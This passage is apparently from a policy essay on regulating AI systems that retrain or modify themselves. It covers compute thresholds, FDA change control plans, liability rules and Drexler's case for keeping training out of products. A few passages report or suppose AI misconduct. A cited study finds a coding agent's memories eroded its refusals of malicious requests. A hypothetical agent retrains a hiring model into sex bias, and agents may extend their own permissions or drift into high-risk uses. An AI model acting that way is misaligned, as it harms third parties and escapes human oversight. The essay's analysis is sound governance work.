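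The computing threshold excludes almost all learning at a customer's site. Suppose the invoice assistant uses a model with 7 billion weights and trains on 200 invoices a night, each 1,000 tokens long. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so one pass through the invoices needs about 8.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. At that rate, the nightly updates would take more than 30 million years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

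That is reasonable for laws aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models, but it means these laws do little to govern packaged generators in ordinary products. If a developer released a frontier model that kept training itself, the duty to report would depend on the developer's own definition of a substantial modification. An editable generator would make that definition hard to apply, because the model could change a lot between the developer's checks.

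### Gains outside the model

Rules based on the model can also miss changes that do not alter the weights. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "non-model gains" for improvements that do not come from pre-training or standard later training. These gains can come from more computing time per answer, a better harness, specialised fine-tuning, or access to restricted resources such as classified data.

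One cited example is Big Sleep, a Google system that gave a language model tools such as a code browser and a debugger. It was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. Another is a method that lets a small model with 4 billion weights perform about as well as larger reasoning models by combining many attempts at an answer. Harness improvements are often cheap, and others can freely copy a good design once it is published. A developer therefore can't test every system that others might build on its model.

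The self-changing agents described earlier support this argument. In *SIA*, most of the improvement on the legal test came from changes to the harness, and Shao and colleagues found that a coding agent's own memories made it refuse far fewer malicious requests. A law that covers only modified models would not apply to either change.

Goemans and colleagues expect continual learning to worsen the problem, because a model that was safe at release could later drift or lose its safety training. They accept that most systems built on frontier models do not significantly extend their capabilities, and they want to supplement rules on models rather than replace them. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in sharing responsibility with the companies that build on its models, but the evidence for their central claim comes from several developers and research groups.

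The AI Act can deal better with these gains because its definition refers to a change to a system. Schnurr recommends that the Commission's guidelines cover changes to prompts, tools, safety filters and human oversight, as well as to the model. He does not list an agent's memory separately, but the guidelines should include it, since the agent may rewrite its memory more often than anything else.

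Goemans and colleagues also propose a more realistic target for testing before release, which is to estimate what someone with given resources could get a model to do within a given time. Developers of a packaged generator would also need to estimate what the system could turn itself into over that time without anyone trying to misuse it. The simulated histories that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose would be one way to do this.

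## Approving a process of change in advance, and fields that forbid learning in use

A regulator can decide in advance which changes to a learning product it will accept and how the maker must test them, even though nobody can list everything the product might become. The maker may then release later versions without applying again, as long as it follows those rules. In the earlier notation, the regulator approves A(0), the first version, together with part of G, the generator that will produce the later versions.

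The reasoning resembles a mathematical proof by induction. If the first version is safe, and every permitted update keeps a safe version safe, then all later versions are safe too. The regulator therefore has to examine only the first version and the update procedure. The assumption about updates is the weak point, because real tests sometimes pass a bad update.

### The US change plan

FDA proposed this approach for AI medical devices in a 2019 discussion paper. Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A company that significantly changes a medical device normally has to apply to FDA again. Section 515C removes that requirement for changes that follow a "predetermined change control plan" FDA authorised with the device. Plans are optional and open to every type of device, and FDA has drafted separate guidance on plans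 for devices in general.

The current guidance for AI is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a reissue of a text from December 2024. FDA recommends that a plan have three parts:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for making, testing and releasing the changes
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, both separately and together

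In FDA's 2024 edition, the protocol covers how the company will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release and monitor the result. The company sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers. If an update fails, the company must record the failure and hold the update back. It may test again if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Retesting is reasonable when a test computer breaks down, but a company that searched hard enough for such causes could give a bad update several chances to pass.

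FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest one, which guards against bio-creep. Section 515C also limits drift between competing products. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are "substantially equivalent" to an older device. If the older device has a change plan, the new device has to match the version that FDA cleared, not a version its maker later changed under the plan.

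A planned change must keep the device within its intended use. FDA gives the hypothetical example of an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the monitor still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. After one round of retraining, the maker notices that the model can also predict instability before it begins. The maker can't offer this as a new use without applying again, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The safeguard works here because the maker noticed the new ability and wanted to advertise it. If a system changed itself at a customer's site, someone would have to check it for new abilities.

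If a company departs from its plan, FDA may seize the product or seek a court order. FDA also considers the company's quality system, meaning its procedures for controlling design and production, and must refuse to approve the highest-risk devices if that system is inadequate. It therefore approves an organisation's way of working as well as its software.

### Automatic and local changes

The plan has to state whether a person takes part in each change or software makes it automatically. It also has to state whether the change will be global, meaning the same on every device, or local, meaning different from one site or patient to another. The combinations look like this:

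| | Same change everywhere | Different changes at each site |
|---|---|---|
| A person takes part | The vendor tests a new version and sends it to all hospitals | An engineer adjusts one hospital's copy to its scanner |
| Software acts alone | The vendor's servers retrain the model and release it overnight | Each hospital's copy retrains itself |

A packaged generator that works without human approval belongs in the bottom right-hand cell. FDA will consider plans for all four cells. In FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), an official confirmed that the guidance covers devices that learn continuously, but FDA gives little detail on how such a plan could succeed. It suggests limiting what automatic updates may do, asks makers to explain which local conditions justify a local change, and urges them to discuss their plans with FDA before applying.

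Several routine requirements become awkward when every copy learns separately. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), each new version needs a new unique device identifier, and the company's procedures should cover monitoring in real use and plans for rollback. If FDA applied the identifier rule literally, a device that retrained itself nightly at 200 hospitals would need 18,000 identifiers in 90 days. FDA also wants the information supplied with a device to describe the version in use, including site-specific changes. Software could generate these descriptions, but hospital staff would have little time to read a new one every day.

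### How MIM Contour may change

Clinicians planning radiotherapy outline the organs near a tumour on a scan so that they can design a dose that spares those organs. MIM Contour ProtégéAI+, from GE HealthCare's subsidiary MIM Software, draws these outlines automatically, and a clinician checks and corrects them. FDA cleared an earlier version in February 2025 without a change plan. It cleared version 2.0 with one on 27 March 2026 and has published a summary of the plan (FDA, 2026).

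The plan allows five kinds of change. MIM may add models for more parts of the body, add models for scans from certain Elekta radiotherapy machines, and adapt its existing models to those scans after retesting them. It may also retrain models on better data or with a network design that FDA has already cleared.

Suppose MIM gathers more varied scans and retrains the model that outlines the prostate. It has to test the new model on scans that it did not use for training and for which specialists have supplied the correct outlines. There are three tests:

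- **Overlap.** The Dice score is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. Two outlines that each cover 100 pixels and share 80 of them score 0.8. New structures need at least 0.5, 0.65 or 0.8, depending on their size. For structures that MIM has already released, its earlier published results determine the pass mark.
- **Distance.** The average gap between the two outlines must be less than 3 millimetres.
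- **Clinicians' ratings.** The average must be at least 3 out of 5, where 3 means that correcting the outline takes less time than drawing a new one.

The prostate outline has to pass two of these tests. Because the model has been retrained, it passes the overlap or distance test only if it also does about as well as MIM's most recent release. MIM then estimates how much redrawing the outlines would need as a set, and checks the results for groups such as different ages, sexes and scanner types. If the results are satisfactory, MIM tells customers about the update and sends them notes on the changes and any cautions. Each customer decides whether to install it.

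A structure needs to pass only two of the three tests, so it can qualify despite a weakness. In the tests for version 2.0, clinicians gave the outlines of the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross, an average rating of 2.6. Those outlines still qualified because they passed the other two tests.

The comparison with the most recent release could also allow bio-creep if MIM kept the margin from its version 2.0 tests for every retraining. In those tests, MIM treated two Dice scores as equivalent if it could be confident that the new one was less than 0.1 lower. The pass mark based on earlier results should limit bio-creep, although a structure can fail the overlap test and still qualify by passing the other two tests.

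GE HealthCare (2026) expects to release new models faster under the plan, which is plausible because it can skip a separate application for each one. But the generator stays with MIM, people do much of the testing, and all customers receive the same release. In FDA's guidance, such changes are classed as manual and global.

A hospital would find it hard to apply this protocol to its own copy of the software, and no hospital could do so every night. The tests for version 2.0 used scans of 189 patients from seven institutions. Where MIM needed new reference outlines, a specialist in radiation dosage drew them, and a team of such specialists and then a cancer doctor reviewed them.

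The hospital's copy could instead learn from the corrections clinicians make in their routine work. But clinicians start from the software's own drafts. If a busy clinician leaves a slightly wrong outline in place, the error becomes part of the reference answer, and the next model is scored as correct for repeating it. FDA raises this problem in its guidance when it asks makers whether errors in their reference answers are independent of the device's errors.

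### Few plans, and little learning in use

FDA's public database shows whether each clearance includes a change plan. Plans are still uncommon. By mid-2025, perhaps a few dozen of the more than 1,200 entries on FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had one. Later examples include a system for diagnosing disease from digital images of tissue (Imaging Technology News, *Proscia Gets FDA Clearance for Concentriq AP-Dx*, 2026) and one that measures the heart on MRI scans, whose models may improve "within pre-specified bounds" (Hodson, *Heartvue.ai, Innolitics Achieve FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Cardiac MRI Analysis Platform*, 2026). Interest is also growing outside the US, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025).

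When FDA completed its guidance in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that all AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change in use. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that FDA has authorised an AI device that continuously retrains its own model.

Some devices do adapt in a narrower way. The iLet, an automated insulin pump that FDA cleared in 2023, starts with only the user's body weight and then adjusts its dosing to that person's glucose readings, using a fixed procedure that changes a small set of dosing values. Engineers can test how such a procedure responds to extreme readings and limit the doses it may give. FDA therefore seems willing to accept learning in use when the range of possible changes is small enough to examine.

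### Learner plates in Britain and notices in Japan

In 2023, the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, agreed with the FDA and Health Canada on principles for change plans, the first of which is that a plan should be focused and bounded. *Regulating Medical AI Like Learner Drivers* (Yesil, 2026) describes a broader approach that a UK commission recommended in September 2026. New medical AI would receive provisional "L-plates", like a learner driver's, and work under strict limits while its makers gathered evidence in real clinics. Authorisation would come in stages, and monitoring would continue as long as the product was in use.

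A US change plan relies mainly on tests that the maker runs before releasing each update, while the British proposal puts more weight on what happens after release. The British approach would help with faults that appear only in one hospital, such as those caused by its computer systems or its mix of patients. It could also suit a packaged generator, because a regulator could give a learning device more freedom once it had a good record. But if the device kept changing, that record would describe earlier versions.

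Yesil's main objection is that monitoring would shift work from developers to hospitals, and that the National Health Service already struggles with old computer systems and staff shortages. Without extra money, provisional approval could leave useful products stuck at the first stage. This problem would be worse for devices that learned locally, because each hospital would have a different version to monitor and could rely less on the experience of other hospitals.

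Since 2020, Japan has had a scheme for planned improvements called IDATEN. A company asks the regulator to confirm a plan for later changes to a device, and can then make each confirmed change by sending a notice instead of applying for approval. Like FDA's plans, this spares the company a full review each time. The notices also give the regulator a running record of changes, whereas a US company generally keeps that record in its own files until it next applies. Notices are practical for a few updates a year, but if a device updated separately at every hospital every night, the regulator could not usefully read them all.

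### A carmaker's update process

UN Regulation 156, which entered into force in 2021 and applies in the EU and Japan among other places, deals with software updates for vehicles. A carmaker must show an approval authority that it has a sound process for managing them, and the authority's certificate lasts for up to three years. The carmaker has to do the following:

- identify the software versions in each type of vehicle and keep data for checking that nobody has tampered with them
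- check before an update that it is compatible with the vehicles that will receive it
- work out whether the update affects any system that the authority has approved
- tell owners what the update is for
- make sure that a vehicle can return to its earlier software, or to a safe state, if an update fails

If an update affects an approved system, the carmaker may have to go back to the authority before releasing it. The certificate therefore covers how the carmaker handles updates, not the updates themselves. This is more flexible than the FDA's approach because the carmaker doesn't have to list future changes in advance, but it exempts fewer important changes from review.

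The regulation assumes that someone at the carmaker prepares an update and decides whether it matters. A car that retrained its own driving model overnight would skip that decision. The carmaker could instead let the car collect data and train a candidate model, then test that model at its own premises. The new model would then reach the road through the process that the authority assessed.

### Aviation and Chinese medical devices

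The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that learn offline and are frozen by the time of approval. The maker of a system that learned in flight would have no agreed way to show that it was safe, though the paper does not ban such systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration treats AI that has finished learning and AI that is still learning as separate safety problems.

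The restriction fits the way aviation authorities approve equipment. EASA's method checks the training data, then the training process, then the trained model, and finally the version of the model that runs on the aircraft's computer. If the model kept learning, the last two checks would soon apply to a model no longer in use.

Testing alone could not easily show that a retrained system is safe. For large airliners, a failure that could destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which in practice means about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers therefore rely heavily on analysing a known design, and retraining changes the design. Much aviation AI will do less critical work, such as advising pilots. But pilots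 also need to know how such a system behaves, and their training could become out of date if the system changed between flights.

China's medical-device regulator is more explicit. In its 2022 guideline on AI devices, it tells makers to switch off any self-learning function or to run it without putting its results into use. The main reasons are that a device that updates itself quickly could become less safe in ways that are hard to predict and control, and that its users would also become its developers, which would make it harder to determine who is responsible for it. Makers may use what the function has learned to prepare a new version under their own quality controls, and then apply to change the device's registration where the rules require it.

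The option to run the learning function without using its results is valuable because makers can test learning without exposing patients to the changed model. A hospital could keep the frozen model in service while a hidden copy learns from the same patients' data. The maker could compare the two to see whether learning would have helped, and at which hospitals it would have gone wrong. Regulators that want evidence about learning in use could ask for such trials before allowing it.

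### Frozen systems also get worse

The main objection to these restrictions is that a frozen model can become less accurate as patients, equipment and treatments change. Suppose 10% of patients with certain test results used to develop kidney damage, and better care has cut the figure to 5%. A model frozen before then will still report a risk of 10%, and doctors may give patients treatment they don't need.

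Davis and colleagues found this pattern in a 2017 study of US veterans' hospitals. They built seven models to predict sudden kidney injury and followed them for nine years. The models remained good at ranking patients from low to high risk but increasingly overstated the risk, so a hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed the decline.

A model's performance can also decline suddenly. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients so much that the model was producing false alarms.

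These cases show that a frozen model needs monitoring and updates, but they are weaker evidence that it should retrain itself. A decline that takes years gives a vendor enough time to retrain the model, test it and release a new version under a change plan. In a sudden crisis, a self-updating model would have had to learn from a few unusual patients whose outcomes the hospital did not yet know, so switching the model off was probably safer. The case for learning in use is strongest where conditions change faster than the vendor can respond and correct answers arrive quickly, as they do for an insulin pump that measures glucose every few minutes.

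When updates need fresh approval, a ban on learning in use can also leave patients with a worse version, because a company may put off a useful correction if the application is slow or expensive. Change plans reduce this problem without putting the generator in the product, so they are a good answer to most of the objection to the ban.

### Plans for systems that can edit the generator

Advance approval works well for a fixed generator because the same procedure will make every later version, so the regulator can have that procedure tested and set limits based on the results. The exception for planned learning in Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act also depends on foreseeing how the system will change.

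An editable generator undermines the reasoning for advance approval. The regulator has evidence that G(0) turns one safe version into another. If the system has rewritten its training procedure 30 times, that is weak evidence about G(30), and new versions may fail in ways that the designers of the acceptance test never considered. FDA also treats the plan as part of the device and expects a new application for almost any change to it, so a device that rewrote its own approved protocol would depart from its plan with the first edit and put its maker in breach.

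A maker could still give the system some choice. For example, the plan might list 20 permitted settings for the training script, let the device choose among them, and keep the acceptance test on a separate server. The generator would in effect still be fixed, and the maker could test each setting in advance. The maker could go further and ask the regulator to approve only the test and limits on the results, leaving the system free to invent its own training methods. Everything would then depend on the test, but FDA currently asks for more. It also asks how a company will select data and retrain the model, because a sound method can prevent faults that a test on a few hundred patients would miss.

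Regular reassessment could help if it came often enough. A three-year certificate is reasonable for a carmaker whose engineers occasionally revise their update process and record their changes. If an AI agent ran that process and could rewrite it every night, the process could change more than a thousand times before the authority reassessed it.

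## Who answers for a system that has changed itself

If a carmaker's engineers write a faulty update, the carmaker is responsible for it. It is harder to say who is responsible when a system makes the update itself, at a customer's site and from the customer's data. The usual candidate is whoever had control, meaning the power to start the change, stop it or inspect it. Shipping the generator divides that power:

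| Arrangement | Who starts a change | Who can stop it | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor retrains the model and sends updates | The vendor | The vendor, or a customer that refuses the update | Mainly the vendor |
| The customer runs a training tool that came with the product | The customer | The customer | The customer, though only the vendor may understand the tool |
| A script in the product retrains the model every night | The script, on the vendor's schedule | The customer, if there is an off switch | The customer has the data, and the vendor understands the script |
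| An agent decides to retrain its own model | The agent | Whoever controls the agent's permissions | Whoever kept records, if anyone did |

With the nightly script, the vendor decided that the system would change, but the customer's data determines how, and perhaps nobody looks at the result. With the agent, perhaps nobody decided anything. An AI system can't pay a fine or compensation, so the law has to assign responsibility among the people and companies around it.

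### How a customer becomes a provider

Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system that somebody else built if it puts its own name on the system or makes a substantial modification to it. A company also becomes the provider if it gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Like the other high-risk rules, Article 25 does not apply yet.

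The new provider takes on the legal duties, including the conformity assessment. The original provider is no longer responsible for that system as its provider, but must give the new provider the information and technical access it needs. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

Schnurr finds several gaps in this arrangement. A company that modifies a system seems to have no direct duty to tell the original provider. A vendor with many customers may not be able to see what they do with its system. It is also unclear whether a vendor whose terms forbid high-risk changes must back up the prohibition with technical safeguards. A vendor that forbids such changes but ships a training script that can make them should get little benefit from the prohibition.

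### A hiring tool that nobody chose to modify

Suppose an employer uses one open-weights model for both its coding agent and its hiring tool, much like the shared model in Irregular's experiment. Managers complain that the tool misreads foreign qualifications, and an engineer asks the agent to fix it. The agent retrains the shared model, and the new version reads the qualifications correctly but ranks women lower.

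The change is probably a substantial modification, because the original assessment did not cover it and it affects compliance. But Article 25 applies to a "distributor, importer, deployer or other third-party", and an agent is none of these. One could argue that the employer made the change, because the agent was working for it with permissions it had granted. One could also argue that nobody made the change, which would leave the vendor as the provider of a version it has never seen.

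In this case, holding the employer responsible makes more sense, because it chose to use one model for both jobs and let the agent replace that model. If a vendor sold the agent and the hiring tool as one product, with retraining switched on, the vendor should remain the provider. The employer might have done nothing except report a fault, while the vendor had built everything that turned the report into new weights. The vendor's system would need a new assessment, but neither company may realise this unless the product alerts someone to the retraining.

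Responsibility for a change of purpose is even harder to assign because, Schnurr warns, an agent may drift into a high-risk use that nobody chose. He wants the Commission's guidelines to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the company in whose environment it acts. He also warns that too low a threshold would turn many ordinary customers into providers of high-risk systems just for using a general assistant.

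Permissions would be a practical basis for dividing responsibility. If an agent needs access to the training tools before it can retrain a model, the company that granted the access could reasonably be held responsible. This works less well for an editable generator that can extend its own permissions. Responsibility would then have to fall on whoever gave it that ability, perhaps months before the harmful change.

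### One third of the original computing power

The AI Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, and a company that modifies such a model can become the provider of the result. According to Schnurr, the Commission looks at whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use the amount of computation as an indicator of this. A company counts as a provider if its modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for most general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. A company that becomes a provider this way has duties only for its own modification.

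Suppose the invoice assistant's model has 7 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²³. The nightly training described earlier uses about 8.4 × 10¹⁵ operations each night. Even if the Commission added up the training from every night, the customer would take about 68,000 years to reach the threshold.

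Like the thresholds in California and New York, this one keeps small businesses out of rules meant for model developers but misses almost all self-modification at a customer's site.

A company that modifies a model only for internal use can generally avoid these duties, even above the threshold. According to Schnurr, the company loses this exemption if the internal process is essential to a product or service for others, if it affects people's rights, or if the model has systemic risk. He points out that a back-office model can gradually come to support a service for customers. The company may not notice this shift if several services share a model that keeps retraining itself.

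### The Product Liability Directive

The AI Act determines who must assess a system, but other laws mostly govern compensation for harm. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

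Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law. If a country is late, an injured person there generally can't rely directly on the directive against a company, because directives bind governments. The country's courts would apply existing national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as its wording allows. Two people hurt by the same product in different countries could therefore have claims of different strength.

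Suppose a robot lawnmower retrains itself every night and stops when its camera detects something in the grass. Its owner keeps overriding stops caused by fallen leaves. After two months the mower has learned to ignore small objects, and it injures a child's foot.

The mower's maker can escape liability under the directive by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the mower was sold. But it loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, and the cause was within its control. A maker has control if it changes the product, authorises somebody else to change it, or is merely able to supply updates. If the mower can receive updates over the internet, its maker is probably still in control after two months.

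Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning. If the maker keeps control after the sale, the court judges the product as it was when that control ended. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the directive's articles, adds that a maker who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

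These rules suit self-changing systems better than Article 25 does, because they work even if nobody chose the harmful change. They also apply much the same whether the generator is fixed or editable. If the mower had rewritten its own training script, the maker would still have sold a mower that could do so.

The owner's overrides would not reduce the child's compensation, since a maker stays fully liable even when somebody else's actions contributed to the injury. National law might let the maker recover part of the money from the owner. If the mower had injured the owner instead, a court could reduce the compensation to reflect the owner's fault.

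The maker can also be liable for failing to send an update. If it learns that several mowers have started to ignore small objects but sends no correction, it can't rely on the defence that the mowers were safe when sold. It does not have to give every customer the latest model, because a product is not defective just because a better version exists. Correcting mowers that learn separately may be difficult, though, since the same correction might work on one mower and fail on another. Restoring the original model would also erase what each mower had learned about its own garden.

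The broad definition of control gives makers a reason to cut the connection they use to send updates, because they could then argue that their control ended at the sale. Courts should be sceptical, because the mower already contained the training script when it was sold. If nothing in the script limited what the mower could unlearn, its design was arguably defective from the start.

Proving what went wrong is also hard, because the version that caused the injury may have lasted only one night. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker doesn't. It must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that a defect is likely. The maker can try to disprove either presumption. But a maker only has to disclose evidence it has, and if it keeps no record of the nightly versions, it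 may have little to disclose. In such cases, the presumption based on technical complexity will matter most.

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, takes on the maker's liability. It can avoid liability for defects in parts that its modification did not affect. That exception helps a company that replaces a robotic mower's blade much more than one that retrains the mower's model, because retraining may affect every decision the mower makes.

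Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or loss of data they don't use for work. A company could not claim for money it lost when the invoice assistant paid a bill twice, and a rejected job applicant could not claim for the lost job. Most claims expire ten years after the product reached the market. A substantial modification can restart that period, but a series of small nightly changes may not.

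In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which was meant to make it easier to bring claims based on fault, including some that product liability does not cover. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for legislation and discusses the gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, including the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that supply, build and use an AI system. The same difficulty arises when a hiring tool retrains itself.

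### The SAFE AI Act's liability rule

A US proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would put responsibility more directly on the developer. Three members of Congress released a discussion draft on 2 December 2026 (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A developer therefore could not avoid responsibility by showing that nobody intended the action.

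Like the Product Liability Directive, this rule does not depend on finding a person who chose the harmful action. But the directive covers almost every kind of defective product, while the SAFE AI Act is about frontier models and would normally not cover the invoice assistant or the lawnmower.

The rule raises a hard question for open models. Suppose an agent at a customer's site retrains the frontier model it runs on, and then damages another company's computers. If the retrained model still counts as the original developer's, the developer has to pay for the results of training it never saw. If it does not, the developer could use retraining to escape liability. A test based on control, like the directive's, would be a reasonable compromise. The developer would answer for training it performed or authorised and for any self-training function it built in, but not for training a customer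 added.

Another part of the draft applies to the generator before any harm occurs. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, require companies to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. They think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

The draft is a long way from becoming law. It has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. States could still go further than the proposal, which *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes as "a floor – not a ceiling". *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports on a narrower draft, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties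 to sue developers over harm their agents cause.

### Releasing the weights, or the training tools too

A developer that publishes a model gives up much of its control over later changes. Many open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, come as weights without the data and full pipeline that produced them. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, also publishes the training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models. Frontis-MA1 (2026) includes its training stack too.

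A release of this kind includes a generator, but the generator does nothing until someone runs it. It becomes a packaged generator only when someone connects it to a live system, as Irregular did in its experiment.

Anyone with a model's weights can change it by training an adapter with free software, even without the original training tools. The full set of tools also lets them go back to an early checkpoint, remove bad data and train again from there, although few organisations can afford to repeat the whole process for a large model.

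The law treats the tools more leniently than the model. Under the AI Act, a company that supplies a component or tool for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and help it will give. Tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. The developer of an open release could therefore owe this help for the weights but not for the training code that changes them. The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for it, so a lawnmower maker would be liable for a training script in its product even if volunteers wrote it.

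*Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes a letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations argued that open-weight models widen access, strengthen competition, give users more control and contribute to security. Nvidia has a commercial interest because it sells the chips on which customers run and retrain such models. Slater argues that safety proposals often assume one company controls a product's distribution and can govern what happens afterwards, and that this is often untrue of open-source software.

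User control is a stronger reason to ship the training tools than to ship the weights alone. With the tools, a factory like the bottling plant described earlier can keep adapting its inspection model even if the vendor raises its prices or closes. Outside assessors can also test the training script itself, and researchers who have the original training data can look there for the source of a harmful behaviour instead of guessing at it from the model's answers.

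The main argument against shipping the tools is that customers can then change the system but may not be able to test it. A small employer that retrains its hiring tool may not have enough applicants to detect a bias against one group, and may not know that retraining could have made it the legal provider. Retraining can also remove safeguards, by accident or on purpose.

The vendor also loses much of its ability to correct mistakes. If it keeps the training script on its own premises, it can fix a fault once, retrain the model and send the result to everyone. If it has shipped the script to 200 customers, it has to persuade each of them to install the fix. Models the faulty script has already produced will stay in use until the customers replace them.

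## Whether to keep the generator out of the product

A vendor can avoid many of these problems by keeping the training tools in-house and shipping only the systems they produce. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, has argued that this would not hold AI back.

### Drexler's argument

Many writers had assumed that very rapid progress would come from a single agent that kept rewriting itself until it far surpassed people. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expected it to come from ordinary research and development, with AI doing more and more of the work. The argument runs roughly as follows:

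1. AI improves through research and development, which consists of many separate tasks, such as designing algorithms, building benchmarks and testing systems.
2. If AI can eventually do any human task, it can do these too, and no product has to change itself in the process.
3. Products can therefore stay fixed between releases, and their makers can test each release before anyone uses it.
4. Rapid progress therefore doesn't need agents that transform themselves, and such agents would add risk without adding much value.

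Automation doesn't require self-modification because developing an ability in software means building a system that has it, and the builder doesn't have to change. In 2019, researchers were already using programs to find better neural network designs, and the finished networks did not contain those programs.

Products can stay fixed because software can perform a task without learning from it. Drexler compares such software to an expert who can no longer form long-term memories but still solves hard problems. A translation service doesn't have to train translation models, so "task-focused applications need not themselves incorporate an AI-development apparatus". Keeping development separate also lets people inspect each tool and have independent systems check one another's work. *SIA* had this separation, with its Feedback-Agent staying outside the agent it trained.

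The argument shows at most that fast progress is possible without self-changing products. Customers may still want such products for other reasons.

### Learning at the customer's site

An obvious reason to ship the generator with the product is that customers want a system that learns how they work. Drexler accepts products that adapt to their users, but expects most learning to happen centrally, as it does for self-driving cars. If N cars share their experience, they gather a given amount of it in 1/N of the time one car would need, and the training cost per car also falls to 1/N. When one car runs into a new problem, the maker can fix it for all the others.

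The same applies to the 200 companies that use the invoice assistant. If each receives one unusual customs invoice a year, a copy that learns alone gets one example, while a vendor that pools the data gets 200.

Pooling works less well when customers need different answers. If one company charges hotel bills to travel and another charges them to client projects, a model trained on both companies' records will make mistakes unless its input identifies the company. Drexler argues for pooling only where agents have similar tasks, and bookkeeping is only partly similar from one company to the next. But the vendor could give a frozen model a lookup table of each customer's accounts, so these differences alone don't justify retraining the weights on site.

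Privacy is a stronger objection, because a hospital or law firm may not be allowed to send its data to the vendor. Federated learning partly addresses this. Each site trains its own copy and sends the vendor only the changes to the weights, which the vendor combines into one new version and tests before release. But those changes can still reveal something about the data, and the vendor can't check the original examples for mistakes.

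Local learning can also be faster, since nobody has to wait for the vendor's next release, though this advantage is often smaller than it sounds. Cursor retrains centrally, yet its five-hour cycle is shorter than the invoice assistant's nightly one. The advantage is clearer for devices like the insulin pump and for products without a reliable connection.

### Pressure to build self-changing agents anyway

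In *Book Review* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander found Drexler's picture plausible but had three doubts. Some problems, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, have few past examples to train on, so a system would need common sense and the ability to learn while working on them. Agents might also be easier to train than services, for example by having them compete in simulated worlds. And good thinking may depend on choosing what to look at, such as which books to read, so a system that makes those choices for itself might outperform one that doesn't.

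According to Alexander, Drexler accepts that some systems may need to learn while in use, but thinks they can still be services rather than agents with their own goals. This matters for packaged generators because a service that keeps learning, such as a spam filter, becomes different from the version that was tested, whether or not it is considered an agent.

Alexander also expected pressure to build agents because they would be more effective, and did not understand why Drexler disagreed. Drexler's reason is that customers value what a system does for them, and a collection of separate services could do the same things. At a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, an audience member asked whether a system that combined general learning with universal competence would be more competitive. Drexler replied that agents are useful but doubted that learning everything is a single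 task. He could not see what reward would train one system in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis.

Language models have made that reply less convincing, because a single model now covers a very wide range of subjects. After GPT-4 appeared, Drexler conceded that such models significantly weakened his claim that one general system would be too complex, though he did not think they refuted it. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than an equally capable group of specialised ones.

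The makers of OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and MOSS evidently see value in letting a product change itself. These systems mostly change text or code, where a single correction can be useful immediately. There is much less evidence that customers benefit from a product that retrains its own weights.

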